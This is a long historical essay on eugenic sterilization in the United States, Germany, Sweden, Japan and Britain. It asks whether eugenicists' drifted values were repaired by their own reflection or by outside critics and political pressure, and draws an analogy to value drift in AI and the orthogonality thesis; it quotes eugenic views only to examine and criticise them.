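# Social Correction and Internal Reflection in Repairing Drifted Values: Eugenics and the Case of AI

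## Eugenics, value drift and the question of what repairs them

Eugenics was a movement to improve human heredity by controlling who has children. It took shape in Britain in the 1880s, reached its height in the 1920s, and won over scientists, doctors and social reformers across much of the world. Under laws that eugenicists had promoted, surgeons in Germany, the United States, Sweden and Japan sterilized more than half a million people, most without real consent. Later generations came to see this as a grave moral error, and Sweden and Japan have compensated survivors.

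The history of eugenics bears on artificial intelligence because many eugenicists were educated and well-meaning, and reasoned from what they took to be the best science of their day. They still arrived at values that most of their grandchildren found repugnant. The error was later corrected, at least in part. If the eugenicists corrected it through their own further thinking, there is some reason to hope that an AI could catch similar mistakes of its own. If the correction came from opponents, lost wars and the people who were sterilized, that hope depends on whether an AI would ever face anything comparable.

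### From a theory of heredity to the operating table

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Wilson (2017), in *Eugenics and Philosophy*, reduces the doctrine to the observation that desirable and undesirable traits run in families and the idea that a society can change how common they are by intervening in who reproduces. Neither is absurd, since stockbreeders rely on both. But eugenicists also ranked people. Levine and Bashford (2010), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on the movement's history, treat as central to eugenics the belief that some human lives counted for more than others to the state, the nation, the race or the future. "Positive" eugenics meant getting the favored to have more children, and "negative" eugenics meant getting the rest to have fewer.

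Galton thought of eugenics as kindness. Natural selection works by overproduction and early death, and he proposed to replace it with processes "more merciful and not less effective."

Two developments in biology gave the program its hard edge. In 1892 the German biologist August Weismann published his theory of an unchanging "germ plasm" that parents hand on to their children, and in 1900 botanists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's work on inherited factors. If nothing that happens in a person's life alters what that person passes on, then better schools and housing cannot improve the stock, and only control of reproduction can. (Where scientists still believed that acquired traits could be inherited, as many in France and Latin America did, eugenicists leaned toward public health and child care.)

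Support for eugenics crossed party lines. Levine and Bashford judge that eugenics was probably linked as strongly to the progressive left as to Nazism. Its advocates included Indian nationalist feminists, some early-twentieth-century rabbis, and doctors who saw it as a route to status and public money.

Eugenic sterilization laws grew out of the asylums. Researchers drew up family trees of "defective" households and used the new intelligence tests to identify the "feebleminded," a loose label that they treated as a heritable condition. Institutions already held many people given this label, and sterilizing them looked cheaper than confining them through their fertile years. Indiana passed the first sterilization law in 1907.

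Sterilization laws spread haltingly after that. *States of Eugenics* (Wellerstein, 2011), a study of California, cites a survey by the American eugenicist Harry Laughlin showing that by early 1921 fifteen states had passed such laws, but courts had struck down five of them and one state had repealed its own. Laughlin wrote a model statute and pressed for a test case, which came in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). In that case the US Supreme Court accepted that compulsory sterilization was no more severe than compulsory vaccination. More than thirty states eventually had such laws. Germany followed with a national law in 1933, and the Nordic countries legislated in the same period.

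### How many, and when

The totals for eugenic sterilization (surgery to stop people judged hereditarily unfit from having children) come from records of very uneven quality. Wellerstein calls the American figure misleadingly precise because many operations went unreported, though he trusts its order of magnitude. The German figure, from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, is an estimate.

Sweden's figure counts everyone sterilized under the laws of the time, including many women who wanted the operation. The Swedish government's *Redogörelse för steriliseringsfrågan i Sverige åren 1935–1975* (2001), a report to parliament, puts about half the cases in that voluntary group. The state inquiry behind that report, published as *Steriliseringsfrågan i Sverige 1935–1975* (2000), had researchers read a sample of 1,074 application files to separate the voluntary cases from the rest, and scaled up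 the result to roughly 21,000 coerced or nearly coerced operations.

The Tokyo Metropolitan Government (2026) puts the number of operations in Japan at about 25,000 in its outline of the national compensation law. A parliamentary investigation found that 65 percent took place without consent (The Japan Times, 2023).

| Country | Law | Sterilizations | How it ended | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
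| United States | State laws, from Indiana in 1907 | 63,643 reported, 1907–1964 | State by state; near zero in California after 1951 | Wellerstein |
| Germany | 1933 | About 400,000 | Nazi rule ended in 1945 | US Holocaust Memorial Museum |
| Sweden | 1934 and 1941 | Nearly 63,000, 1935–1975; about 21,000 coerced or nearly so | Coercion receded from the 1950s; new law in force in 1976 | Swedish inquiry |
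| Japan | 1948 | About 25,000, some 65 percent without consent | Eugenic law ended in 1996 | Tokyo Metropolitan Government; The Japan Times |
| Britain | None; Catholic opposition blocked a proposed law | No national program | – | US Holocaust Memorial Museum |

The British row needs caution because British eugenicists only ever asked for voluntary sterilization, and because the lack of a law does not prove that no one was sterilized. Levine and Bashford cite research on Argentina, where doctors sterilized people for eugenic reasons in the 1930s although the penal code forbade it.

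### The vocabulary of changing values

*Value drift* is a change in an agent's values that its earlier self, or those it affects, would have good reason to reject. For example, a doctor might join an asylum to heal its patients but come to see them as a burden on the race.

An *ontological shift* is a change in an agent's picture of what the world contains, which can leave its old goals without a clear object. For example, someone might spend years trying to save his soul and then stop believing in souls. He then has to decide what the old goal means in the new picture, which is called *goal reinterpretation*. He might conclude that saving his soul was really about living decently, or that the goal had no real meaning and he may do as he likes.

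*Internal reflection* means revising one's values by one's own reasoning, without pressure from people who reject them. For example, a woman might notice on her own that her reasons for not eating dogs apply equally well to pigs. If she continues until her principles and her judgments about particular cases fit together, she has reached what the philosopher John Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. She could reach it either by giving up pork or by deciding that eating dogs is acceptable, so a coherent set of values may still be a bad one.

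*Social correction* is a change in values or conduct caused by critics, opponents, victims or outside events. For example, a slaveholder who frees his slaves because an army has arrived has undergone social correction, even if he still privately approves of slavery.

These terms come up together in a dispute about machines. The *orthogonality thesis*, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. On this view, a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and still have a single trivial goal, for example making paperclips.

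One objection is that the thesis seems to treat a goal as fixed while intelligence increases. Goals are about things in the world, and a more intelligent agent will revise its view of what exists. At some point it has to use that same intelligence to work out what its goal now refers to, so goals and intelligence may not vary as freely as the thesis suggests. A defender can reply that the thesis concerns which combinations are possible, and that having to reinterpret a goal doesn't determine how the agent will reinterpret it. Optimists answer that people have kept decent values through scientific revolutions and that an AI probably would too.

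Eugenics is an awkward case for that answer because it looks like a reinterpretation that went wrong. Darwin's work placed human beings inside nature and subject to its laws. Galton then reinterpreted an old aim, the relief of suffering, for a world in which people were seen as a breeding population. But Levine and Bashford also describe how scientific "proofs" of inferiority in Britain bolstered an existing moral condemnation of paupers. To the extent that this is right, the new biology gave people a better argument for contempt they already felt, and their values drifted less than it seems. Either way, the people who were sterilized had good reason to reject the result.

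### Belief, judgment and practice

The end of eugenics can mean the end of any of three things. The first is the belief that feeblemindedness or pauperism passes from parent to child in some simple way, and that sterilization would make it rarer. The second is the judgment that some people matter less, so that others may decide for them whether they have children. The third is the practice of sterilizing them. If eugenics was largely an error of fact, as the philosopher Allen Buchanan holds, we would expect the judgment and the practice to weaken once the beliefs about heredity had gone, but the dates don't fit that pattern neatly.

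Informed belief in eugenics began to weaken early. In the 1930s, leading American and British geneticists attacked the eugenic organizations for mixing prejudice with an outdated account of heredity. One of them, Herbert Jennings, pointed out that healthy carriers would keep passing on a recessive defect no matter how many affected people the state sterilized. But during the same decade, sterilization rates rose in some American states, and Finland, Norway and Sweden passed new sterilization laws. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum attributes part of this to sterilization's appeal outside the movement as a way to cut spending on institutions and poor relief.

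The head of Sweden's institute for race biology, Gunnar Dahlberg, was voicing doubts in the early 1940s. Yet in 1947 the national medical board, which authorized sterilizations, told doctors that preventing the "feebleminded" from reproducing would significantly reduce their number within a couple of generations. A year later the same board acknowledged in a circular that many cases were not hereditary and that some people sterilized young had later reached normal intelligence, but it left the 1947 guidance unchanged until 1975.

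Some eugenic sterilizations were never justified by heredity. Fred Butler, a convinced eugenicist, ran the Sonoma State Home, which sterilized more people than any other California institution. He observed in 1930 that his staff "practically disregard" whether a patient's condition was hereditary, on the grounds that a feebleminded mother could rarely care for children properly. Japan wrote the same reasoning into law with a 1952 amendment, which Ohashi describes in *The Eugenic Sterilization (forced sterilization) and Reproductive Health and Rights*. It extended sterilization to people whose mental illness or disability was not hereditary, with a guardian's consent and a review board's approval. Better genetics could not have undermined the case for these operations, because that case rested on a judgment about who was fit to be a parent.

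The reverse combination also occurred in *reform eugenics*, which from the 1930s dropped much of the race and class doctrine but kept the aim of improving heredity. Wilson credits the category to the historian Daniel Kevles.

Of the three, the judgment is the hardest to date because nobody keeps a record of it. For governments, official admissions give at least a rough date. When Sweden's parliament replaced the sterilization law in 1975, the government wrote in its bill that the old law rested on quite different values. The Swedish inquiry found no deeper discussion of violated rights or abuse at that time. Parliament did not explicitly disown the earlier laws until May 1999, when it voted for compensation.

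In Japan the stages were further apart. DW's *Japan apologizes for forced sterilizations* dates the last operation to 1993 and describes the law as "quietly altered and renamed" in 1996. The Supreme Court of Japan held the eugenic provisions unconstitutional in July 2024 (*2023 (Ju) 1319*), thirty-one years after the last surgery.

### What would count as evidence

To find out what repaired the drifted values, we need to know whose values changed, when, and after what events. It also helps to know what happened in places without social pressure to change.

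The history supports internal reflection if committed eugenicists changed their minds before anyone pressed them to, and if they objected to how eugenics judged people as well as to the efficiency of its method. The support is stronger if the same change occurred in countries without organized opponents. The history supports social correction if change followed specific pressure, if those applying it had never believed in eugenics, and if eugenic operations continued where nobody objected.

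Comparing countries offers a crude test. Sweden's parties broadly agreed on their laws, and Japan's legislators, according to HuffPost, passed theirs unanimously three years after the defeat of Nazi Germany. Britain had access to the same science but also had organized Catholic opposition, and it passed no such law. The comparison favors social correction, but not decisively, because Britain also had a strong liberal tradition against state interference with homes and bodies.

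Consensus like Sweden's can produce a *shared blind spot*, an error that every check misses because all the checks depend on the same assumption or training. Around 1970, Swedish medical textbooks still recommended sterilization to prevent some hereditary diseases. The bishops of the Church of Sweden, who might have been an independent voice, accepted the sterilization law in a 1951 letter, though they warned that serious mistakes had occurred.

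Yet Sweden also supplies some of the better evidence for reflection. Coercion dominated there until about 1955, then gave way to voluntary operations without a new law, a lost war or a court ruling. The Swedish inquiry attributes this mainly to a gradual change in values among doctors, care staff and, above all, society at large. It also says that two outside shocks may have contributed a good deal to the steep fall in operations at institutions in the early 1950s. In 1947 the parliamentary ombudsman, who investigates complaints against officials, condemned the practice of making sterilization a condition of discharge, and in 1950 a scandal over an institution called Bodaborg broke in the press. Parliament did not visibly respond to the ombudsman. *Uptake*, the step at which a detected error changes what the criticized party believes or does, failed in parliament, though it may have succeeded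 among the people running the wards.

Sterilizations can also decline without anyone reconsidering eugenics. The Swedish bill of 1975 listed better contraceptives and the new right to abortion among the changes since the 1940s. In California, individual hospital superintendents decided whom to sterilize, and Wellerstein argues that a history of ideas cannot explain why operations there collapsed after 1949. One superintendent, Leonard Stocking of Agnews State Hospital, sterilized few patients because of his own shifting theories of mental illness, with no apparent regard for their rights. Butler's long tenure at Sonoma ended in 1949, just as the statewide numbers began to fall sharply. Interviewed some twenty years later, he still held that people without a normal parent had "better not be born at all."

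## What eugenicists changed by their own reflection

The case for internal reflection begins in 1913, when eugenics was still gaining ground and a committed eugenicist published a 62-page attack on the most prominent eugenic research in the United States. By 1930 two American psychologists had retracted in print findings that had helped the movement. Leading geneticists who had once supported eugenics were denouncing it, and its American headquarters lost its funding at the end of 1939 after other scientists reviewed its work. The eugenicists who carried on dropped much of the talk of superior races and classes. Most of this happened before the Second World War had discredited eugenics with the public, so eugenicists seem to have found and corrected much of their own error.

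Eugenicists' own reflection did repair their values to some extent. But most of them kept the aim of improving human heredity and revised their evidence, often years after outsiders had pointed out its faults.

### The Galton Laboratory's attack

Charles Davenport, a biologist, directed the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, which sent out field-workers to chart the families of people it considered defective. From these charts he concluded that a single recessive gene caused feeblemindedness. A recessive gene has an effect only in someone who inherits two copies, one from each parent. People with one copy are *carriers*, who seem normal but can pass the gene on. If Davenport was right, two feebleminded parents could pass on only this version of the gene, so all their children should have been feebleminded.

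David Heron, who worked at the Galton Laboratory, a eugenics research unit in London under the statistician Karl Pearson, checked this against the Office's own tables. The Legacies of Eugenics project's summary of his pamphlet, *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*, reports that he found 10 exceptions in one set of 112 cases and 15 in another set of 22, which Davenport had explained away one by one. The Office had told its field-workers to "make a special search" for the relatives the theory required. Some people appeared in one place as having "died early" and in another as having married and had twelve children.

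The method was also circular, as Allen (2011) describes in *Eugenics and Modern Biology*. When two apparently normal parents had a feebleminded child, the investigators assumed that both were carriers. They then searched the family history for ancestors they could describe as feebleminded, often based on local gossip.

In 1914 Pearson and a colleague, Gustav Jaederholm, challenged the idea that the feebleminded were a distinct kind of person. They compared intelligence tests of 301 Stockholm children in special "help classes" with those of 261 ordinary schoolchildren. Over 60 percent of the help-class children scored within the range of the ordinary children, according to the Legacies of Eugenics project's *Pearson and Jaederhølm (1914) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*. Pearson and Jaederholm suspected that schools had picked out many of these children for physical defects, poor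 self-control or bad morals.

Heron and Pearson's criticism of Davenport's school was good work, and it owed little to anyone outside eugenics. *The failure of a scientific critique* (Spencer and Paul, 1998) points out that they identified most of the lapses for which the school is now notorious. Their criticism is evidence that believers can find their own mistakes.

But the critics wanted a better eugenics. Heron counted himself among those with "the highest hopes for the new science", and Allen describes all three men as strong eugenicists who feared that slipshod research would cripple the progress of eugenics. Pearson had shown that no natural line separated the feebleminded from everyone else. In a further pamphlet, listed in the Legacies of Eugenics project's *Pearson (1914) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*, he argued that experts should therefore agree on a standard grade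 of "social inefficiency" at which a person should be segregated, meaning confined away from the rest of society.

The attack also had little effect on its targets. *A reply to Dr. Heron's strictures* (Davenport, 1913) appeared in *Science* that November, and *Reply to the criticism of recent American work by Dr. Heron* (Davenport and Rosanoff, 1914) added another 43 pages. Davenport then carried on much as before. In 1916 he published family charts purporting to show that pellagra, a vitamin deficiency, was inherited, and in 1919 he attributed a love of the sea in naval families to a recessive gene.

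William Bateson, who had led the revival of Mendel's work in Britain, also repeated the error. He told a eugenic audience in 1921 that when the feebleminded interbreed "they have no normal children" (quoted in Barker 1989, *The Biology of Stupidity*), eight years after Heron had printed the counterexamples. This was probably partly because Pearson's statistical school and the Mendelians had been feuding for years, which gave each side an excuse to ignore the other. Eugenicists had detected the error, but almost no one took up the correction.

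### Goddard, Brigham and Muller

Henry Goddard, the psychologist who coined the word "moron," did as much as anyone to spread the theory that Heron attacked. In his 1912 book on the "Kallikaks" of New Jersey, he traced hundreds of supposed defectives to one man's night with a feebleminded girl. When his tests implied that half of a group of immigrants could be feebleminded, he wrote that "it is never wise to discard a scientific result because of apparent absurdity."

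Henry Goddard changed his mind in 1928. NPR's *It Took a Eugenicist to Come Up With Moron* (2014) reports that he concluded the moron's condition was "not incurable" and the feebleminded did not "generally" have to be kept apart in institutions. He added, "I fear I have gone over to the enemy."

This is the best evidence for reflection, because Goddard revised his view of both the facts and how society should treat people. He kept the label, and the word "generally" left room for exceptions. But he plainly knew that others had reached the position before him. Heron had criticized the research on feeblemindedness fifteen years earlier. In 1925 the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who by then was not a eugenicist, called it "extravagant" to claim a single gene for a condition nobody had properly defined. The Gardner Museum's *Henry Herbert Goddard* describes how younger geneticists overturned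 his ideas after the First World War while anthropologists challenged his account of human nature. It also notes that by the 1920s he had left intelligence testing to others, which may have made the admission easier.

Carl Brigham, a psychologist at Princeton, withdrew a more specific claim, which he had made in 1923, that US Army intelligence tests confirmed the mental superiority of "Nordics" over other Europeans. The Army had given the tests to about 1.7 million recruits during the First World War, and Brigham noticed that immigrants who had lived longer in the country scored higher. An obvious explanation is that they had had more time to learn the language and go to school, but Brigham concluded that the quality of immigrants had been falling for decades.

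By 1930 Brigham had decided that comparisons of national and racial groups "may not be made with existing tests." He called his own study one of the most pretentious of its kind and "without foundation." Psychologists who reversed themselves in this way were conceding that nobody could separate the effects of heredity and upbringing in a test score. Ludmerer (1972), in *Genetics and American Society*, which reprints the retraction, observes that they were not necessarily arguing that races were equal. Brigham's wording leaves open the possibility that better tests would one day support the comparison.

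The journalist Walter Lippmann had made the essential objection seven years earlier, when he showed that the army scores correlated more closely with years of schooling than with length of residence. The retraction also came too late to affect policy much, because Congress had already restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe in 1924.

Hermann Muller, a geneticist at the University of Texas, attacked his fellow eugenicists more than he recanted. In August 1932 he told the Third International Congress of Eugenics in New York that there was "no scientific basis" for thinking the lower classes or "less advanced races" genetically inferior in intellect. The New York Times' *Holds Capitalism Bars Eugenic Goal* (1932) reported him as saying that slums were "veritable factories for the production of criminality," whoever the children's parents were, and that the successful financier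 and the successful gangster had similar minds.

He rejected the ranking of classes and races, and with it most of the movement's evidence. But he complained that capitalism made people have children according to what they could afford, when they should consider the genetic worth of the next generation. He argued that there could be "a eugenics worthy of the name" once the public owned the means of production. The Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics* describes him as remaining committed to a positive eugenics based on individual worth.

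In this case too, outsiders had made the criticism first. The anthropologist Franz Boas complained in 1916 that eugenicists had raised "Nature not nurture" to a dogma. By the time Muller spoke, the criticism was respectable enough for a newspaper, and the New York Times' *Genes and Eugenics* (1932), published the same day, criticized "much loose talk about sterilizing the feeble-minded." Muller was also a socialist, so unlike most American eugenicists, he already had a reason to distrust any theory that the rich deserved their position. Even his reflection therefore drew on a political outlook from outside the movement.

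Critics spoke first, but this does not prove that they caused the reversals. Brigham might have reached the same conclusion without Lippmann. Still, a reversal that came seven or fifteen years after the same conclusion appeared in print is poor evidence of what believers would discover alone.

### Those who left and those who stayed

Famous recantations alone could give a misleading picture, since people who quietly drop an opinion rarely leave a statement to quote. Ludmerer's broader study of American geneticists gives the case for reflection some real support. Many of them had been losing interest in eugenics since about the time of the First World War, before any scandal could have driven them away. Several objected on moral as well as scientific grounds. Herbert Jennings accused eugenicists of "racial arrogance," and William Castle, who had taken part in the movement for years, attacked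 research on race crossing by Davenport, his former teacher.

But when left to themselves, these scientists mostly lost interest quietly and went back to their experiments. Ludmerer finds that they turned their private doubts into public criticism mainly in response to politics, first the campaign for the 1924 immigration law and then events in Germany.

Most of them did not give up the idea of eugenics either. The biologist Raymond Pearl is typical. He had written seventeen articles on human heredity between 1908 and 1913, and had looked forward to the federal government taking up eugenics. In 1927 he published one of the fiercest attacks on the movement by a former enthusiast. Yet he argued that eugenics should have "cleaned house," and warned its orthodox believers that they were "doing their cause harm." A year later he founded an international union for population research. According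 to *Confronting the Stigma of Perfection* (Ramsden, 2006), one of its purposes was to assess how birth control might be used to improve the population. In the same encyclopedia article in which he complained of racial arrogance, Jennings wrote that the "better considered aims" of eugenics remained desirable.

Eugenicists also changed their views unevenly, most on race and hardly at all on people whom doctors considered mentally defective. According to the Eugenics Archive, most geneticists still thought such people should not be allowed to reproduce, even after they understood that preventing it would do little good.

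Some leaders never changed their position. Fred Butler, the California superintendent, was still defending sterilization long after he retired. A more troubling example is Ronald Fisher, who founded much of modern statistics and helped create the mathematical theory of evolution. He did revise his evidence. In 1934 a British government committee on sterilization, with Fisher as its only geneticist, dismissed Goddard's work as "unscientific." But *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) recounts that he resigned from the council of Britain's Eugenics Society in 1941 partly because he thought the Society was conceding too much to egalitarian critics.

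In 1948 Fisher wrote a reference for Otmar von Verschuer, a human geneticist who had supported the Nazis. Fisher said that in von Verschuer's position he would have supported them too, because the Nazis had "sincerely wished to benefit the German racial stock," especially by eliminating "manifest defectives."

Leslie Dunn, a geneticist at Columbia University, suggested that some of his colleagues remained cautious eugenicists because they had never worked out the mathematics of selection. He may have been right about them, but his explanation can't apply to Fisher, who understood the mathematics as well as anyone at the time.

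### The reviews of the Eugenics Record Office

The closing of the Eugenics Record Office might seem a better example of self-correction, because in this case somebody acted on the criticism. The Carnegie Institution of Washington had funded Davenport's experimental station at Cold Spring Harbor since 1904, and it took over the costs of the Record Office in 1916. It sent a visiting committee of scientists twice in the 1930s to evaluate the work it was funding.

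Sources disagree on the dates of the visits. Allen gives 1930 and 1937, but 1937 is probably an error. The Eugenics Archive dates the critical review to 1935, and Ludmerer prints part of a letter on the state of eugenics that Dunn, a committee member, sent to the Carnegie Institution's president, John Merriam, on July 3, 1935.

The first committee objected that the Office relied heavily on its field-workers' subjective opinions of the people they met. The second committee found that hardly anyone had used the records and that the staff were spending a disproportionate amount of time and money on "a futile system for indexing" them. It judged most of the Office's work to be without scientific merit and recommended that the Office stop campaigning for sterilization and immigration restriction. By then Davenport had retired and Harry Laughlin, who ran the Office day to day, was in poor health.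 Funding ended on December 31, 1939.

Whether this counts as an inside or an outside check depends on which group we treat as the agent. The reviewers belonged to Davenport's profession, worked on behalf of the institution that employed him, and applied ordinary scientific standards, which he claimed to share. If the agent is the scientific community, we can fairly say that it corrected itself.

But if the agent is the group that believed in the Office's program, the correction came from outside it. The reviews did not persuade either Davenport or Laughlin that his life's work had been a mistake, but the two men lost their funding. Control of that funding was also the main thing the committee had that Heron lacked when he complained about the field-workers' bias in 1913, to no effect.

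The reviewers were concerned with more than card indexes. Dunn wrote to Merriam that he had just been in Germany, where he had seen a government write incomplete knowledge into law along with its racial and class prejudices. He concluded that any program is dangerous unless it keeps responding to new knowledge. What he had seen in Germany probably made him less patient with what he found at Cold Spring Harbor.

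The closure did not settle whether the state should sterilize people. California's hospitals went on doing so in large numbers for another decade.

### Reform eugenics

Eugenics continued after it lost its headquarters. From the 1930s, Frederick Osborn led the American Eugenics Society toward what historians call reform eugenics. (Ludmerer was already using the term in 1972, some years before the Kevles book that is often credited with it.) The reformers accepted much of what critics had said about race and class and put much more weight on environment.

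Ramsden describes their program in the postwar United States as an attempt to improve human heredity in ways compatible with democracy and human diversity. They hoped to do this by influencing patterns of marriage and family size, and they opposed rivals who wanted to breed toward an ideal human type by more direct and even coercive methods. By the 1960s the program had attracted leading geneticists and demographers who would have refused to associate with Davenport.

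This change was substantive. Influencing how many children people choose to have is morally very different from sterilizing them against their will, and the difference would have mattered to a woman in a state institution. Reform eugenics suggests that believers can make a doctrine less cruel while continuing to believe in it.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this example of internal reflection. First, the reformers had a strong incentive to change. Ramsden argues that they designed the new program partly to "remove or obscure the marks of stigma", which came from geneticists, anthropologists, and eventually the public reaction to Nazi Germany. Second, the reformers changed only what criticism of the evidence had challenged. Osborn's movement still assumed that some people's children were likely to be better for the future than others', and that experts could reasonably try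 to influence who had more children. Someone who rejects that assumption will think the reformers fixed the method but kept the original mistake.

### A worked example: the healthy carrier

It may seem surprising that people could correct so many facts and keep the goal. A single case shows how easily it happens.

A eugenicist in about 1910 might believe that the state may stop people from having children if this will spare later generations a serious hereditary defect, and also that healthy, capable people should be free to marry and have families. These beliefs are compatible as long as he thinks that children with the defect come mainly from parents who have it. But he might then learn that the defect is recessive and that most carriers look healthy.

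Let *q* be the harmful version's share of all copies of the gene in the population. If people pair off at random, a child has a chance of *q*² of getting two harmful copies and being affected, and a chance of 2*q*(1 − *q*) of being a carrier. Suppose surgeons sterilize every affected person before they have children. Then only carriers pass on the harmful version, and its share falls from *q* to *q*/(1 + *q*) in the next generation.

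How much good that does depends on how common the defect is. The table compares a common defect with phenylketonuria, a rare inherited metabolic disorder that, at the time, usually left people severely disabled. The British frequencies of phenylketonuria and its carriers come from Penrose's *Phenylketonuria* (1946), and the other figures follow from the formula.

| | Common defect | Phenylketonuria in Britain |
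|---|---|---|
| People affected | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Harmful share of the gene, *q* | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 223 |
| Carriers in the population | 18 in 100 | About 1 in 112 |
| Carriers for each affected person | 18 | About 445 |
| Fall in cases after one generation of sterilizing everyone affected | 17.4 percent | 0.9 percent |
| Generations needed to halve the number of cases | About 4 | About 93 |

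Even the right-hand column flatters sterilization, because people with phenylketonuria almost never had children anyway.

The eugenicist's two beliefs now conflict. If preventing the defect justifies stopping people from having children, it seems to justify stopping a great many healthy people, but he thinks healthy people should be left alone. He has to change something, and he can do so in at least three ways.

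A eugenicist could give up the program. Lionel Penrose, who succeeded Fisher as professor of eugenics at University College London, rejected it in the case of phenylketonuria. Getting rid of the gene would mean sterilizing about one percent of the normal population, and he said that "only a lunatic" would propose that to prevent "a handful of harmless imbeciles." But Penrose, a doctor from a Quaker family who had studied psychoanalysis, had already opposed the eugenics movement for years, so he is not an example of someone who reasoned his way out of it. He could also dismiss the program so briskly because he considered the people it was meant to prevent "harmless."

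A eugenicist could also keep the program and expect less from it. Fisher did this in 1924. He assumed that mental deficiency was recessive, and calculated that sterilizing everyone affected would cut the number of cases by 17.4 percent in one generation and by over 40 percent in three. The table's left-hand column gives the same result, so his arithmetic was correct if about one person in a hundred was affected. Fisher considered this reduction worthwhile, and the Eugenics Society handed out thousands of copies of his article.

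If the danger lies in healthy-looking people, the remaining choice is to widen the program to include them. Heron had taken a step in this direction. Davenport's school advised that "weakness should marry strength," so that the children of a defective parent would be normal. Heron, the more careful scientist, was less permissive. He called the rule dangerous because, on Davenport's own theory, those normal children would be carriers and the defect would stay hidden for generations.

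Goddard (1911) had reasoned similarly about a real child in *Wanted*, an article on adoption. The girl was bright and attractive, but her mother was feebleminded. "Not even the experts can discover anything wrong with her," he wrote, but he warned of what might follow if people assumed that the taint had died out. Others applied the idea to whole populations. In 1938 the zoologist Franklin Shull suggested investigating would-be immigrants' family histories in their home countries, "before they set sail," to catch recessive defects that inspectors at the port could not see. Shull worked for a committee that found posts for scholars whom Hitler had driven out of Germany, and he was no Nazi sympathizer.

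Each of these responses restores coherence. Penrose's refusal fits the facts, and so does Shull's screening of families, because a person who has decided that healthy carriers have no special claim to be left alone is no longer contradicting himself. What separates the two men is how much weight they gave to the people who would bear the cost, and nothing in the genetics of recessive traits could have told them that. (Philosophers have made much the same complaint about reflective equilibrium in general.)

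A defender of reflection might reply that Shull stopped too early. Penrose estimated that about two in three people carry at least one serious recessive defect. A eugenicist who followed the argument to the end would therefore have to count most of his friends, and very likely himself, among the carriers, and he might then start to doubt the premise.

The Kallikak study is discouraging, though the hope is reasonable. In Goddard's account, Martin Kallikak had a feebleminded son with a girl he met one night, and later married a respectable woman and had seven healthy children. Barker points out that, under Goddard's own theory, the feebleminded son must have received one copy of the gene from his father, so Martin was a carrier. Each of the seven children then had an even chance of inheriting the gene, and the chance that all of them escaped it was 1 in 128. The side of the family that Goddard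 had presented as the healthy contrast almost certainly carried the same defect.

A eugenicist could have dealt with this without contradicting himself. He only had to add that the talents of good families outweigh a hidden flaw, which he probably believed already.

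## Outside critics and political opposition before the Second World War

In 1905 Governor Samuel Pennypacker of Pennsylvania vetoed a bill that would have been the first eugenic sterilization law in the United States. He wrote in his veto message that the operation would "inflict cruelty upon a helpless class in the community" that the state had undertaken to protect (quoted in Toner, Schmutzler and colleagues, *The Limits of Morality*, 2019). His objection did not depend on any claim about recessive genes or healthy carriers, so no revision of the genetics could have answered it.

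Eugenicists could usually find a way to reconcile their premises with one another, but critics who had never accepted those premises could reject eugenic policies outright. Before the Second World War, such critics kept sterilization laws out of Britain, and probably out of several of the largest American states. But they changed few eugenicists' minds, and many of these critics were content to see the people who would have been sterilized locked up instead.

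### Similar ideas, different laws

Eugenics began in Britain and had distinguished supporters there, yet Parliament never legalized eugenic sterilization, while American legislatures passed many eugenic laws. Hansen and King (2001), in *Eugenic Ideas, Political Interests, and Policy Variance*, treat this as a puzzle. A British government with a majority can pass almost any law it wants. In America, either of two chambers can reject a bill, an executive can veto it, and a court can strike it down after it passes. Anyone who looked only at these institutions would expect a radical new policy to succeed in Britain and fail in America.

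To explain the difference, Hansen and King compared the British campaign for voluntary sterilization with the American campaign to restrict immigration on eugenic grounds. They chose immigration for the American case because Congress controlled it, which let them compare two national legislatures. Individual states made American sterilization law, whereas Parliament would have had to make it for the whole of Britain.

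The American campaign succeeded in 1924, when Congress passed immigration quotas that favored northern Europeans. Albert Johnson, a congressman who already wanted to restrict immigration, had become chairman of the House immigration committee in 1919 and had asked Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office for a series of studies. Laughlin counted the inmates of state institutions by nationality and reported that recent immigrants had more "inborn socially inadequate qualities" than older stocks.

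Hansen and King conclude that an idea is likely to become law when politicians believe that adopting it serves their own interests, when those who adopt it have both the enthusiasm and enough power to push it through, and when it comes at a time when people associate it with success rather than with a notorious failure.

| Condition | American immigration quotas | British sterilization |
|---|---|---|
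| Politicians gain from the idea | Restriction was already popular, and eugenics made it look scientific | Labour and Catholic opposition made open support risky |
| A committed politician has the power to act | Johnson chaired the House committee | The health minister privately agreed but would not take the risk |
| Timing helps | Congress acted in 1924 | The official report appeared in 1934, just after Germany's sterilization law took effect |

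The weakness of this design is that it compares keeping foreigners out with operating on citizens. British workers who feared sterilization could vote in British elections, but people still in Naples or Warsaw had no vote in American ones. Restriction also had American supporters who cared little about heredity, including trade unions worried about wages. The contrast might therefore show only that it is easier to win support for exclusion than for sterilization. Hansen and King reply that this can't be the whole explanation, since Americans adopted sterilization as well. That is a fair point, but it relies on the state laws they had left out of the comparison.

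Two cases cannot settle the matter. The study is more convincing on Britain, where ministry files record what the politicians thought and why they held back.

### The British campaign

The Eugenics Society stepped up its campaign after 1929, when an official committee on mental deficiency praised the "science of eugenics" and suggested that poor mental endowment might be the chief cause of chronic pauperism and repeated crime. The Society set up its own committee to draft a sterilization bill. One of the members, the Labour MP Major Archibald Church, asked the House of Commons for permission to introduce it on July 21, 1931.

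Church's bill would have allowed a "mental defective" to be sterilized if the patient, a relative or guardian, the national Board of Control and a magistrate all agreed. The Evening Post (1931), a New Zealand newspaper, listed the novelist H. G. Wells and the Anglican bishop of Birmingham among his backers, and Church claimed the support of 53 local councils. According to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, he told MPs that in his own opinion the bill was "merely a first step" toward compulsory sterilization of the unfit.

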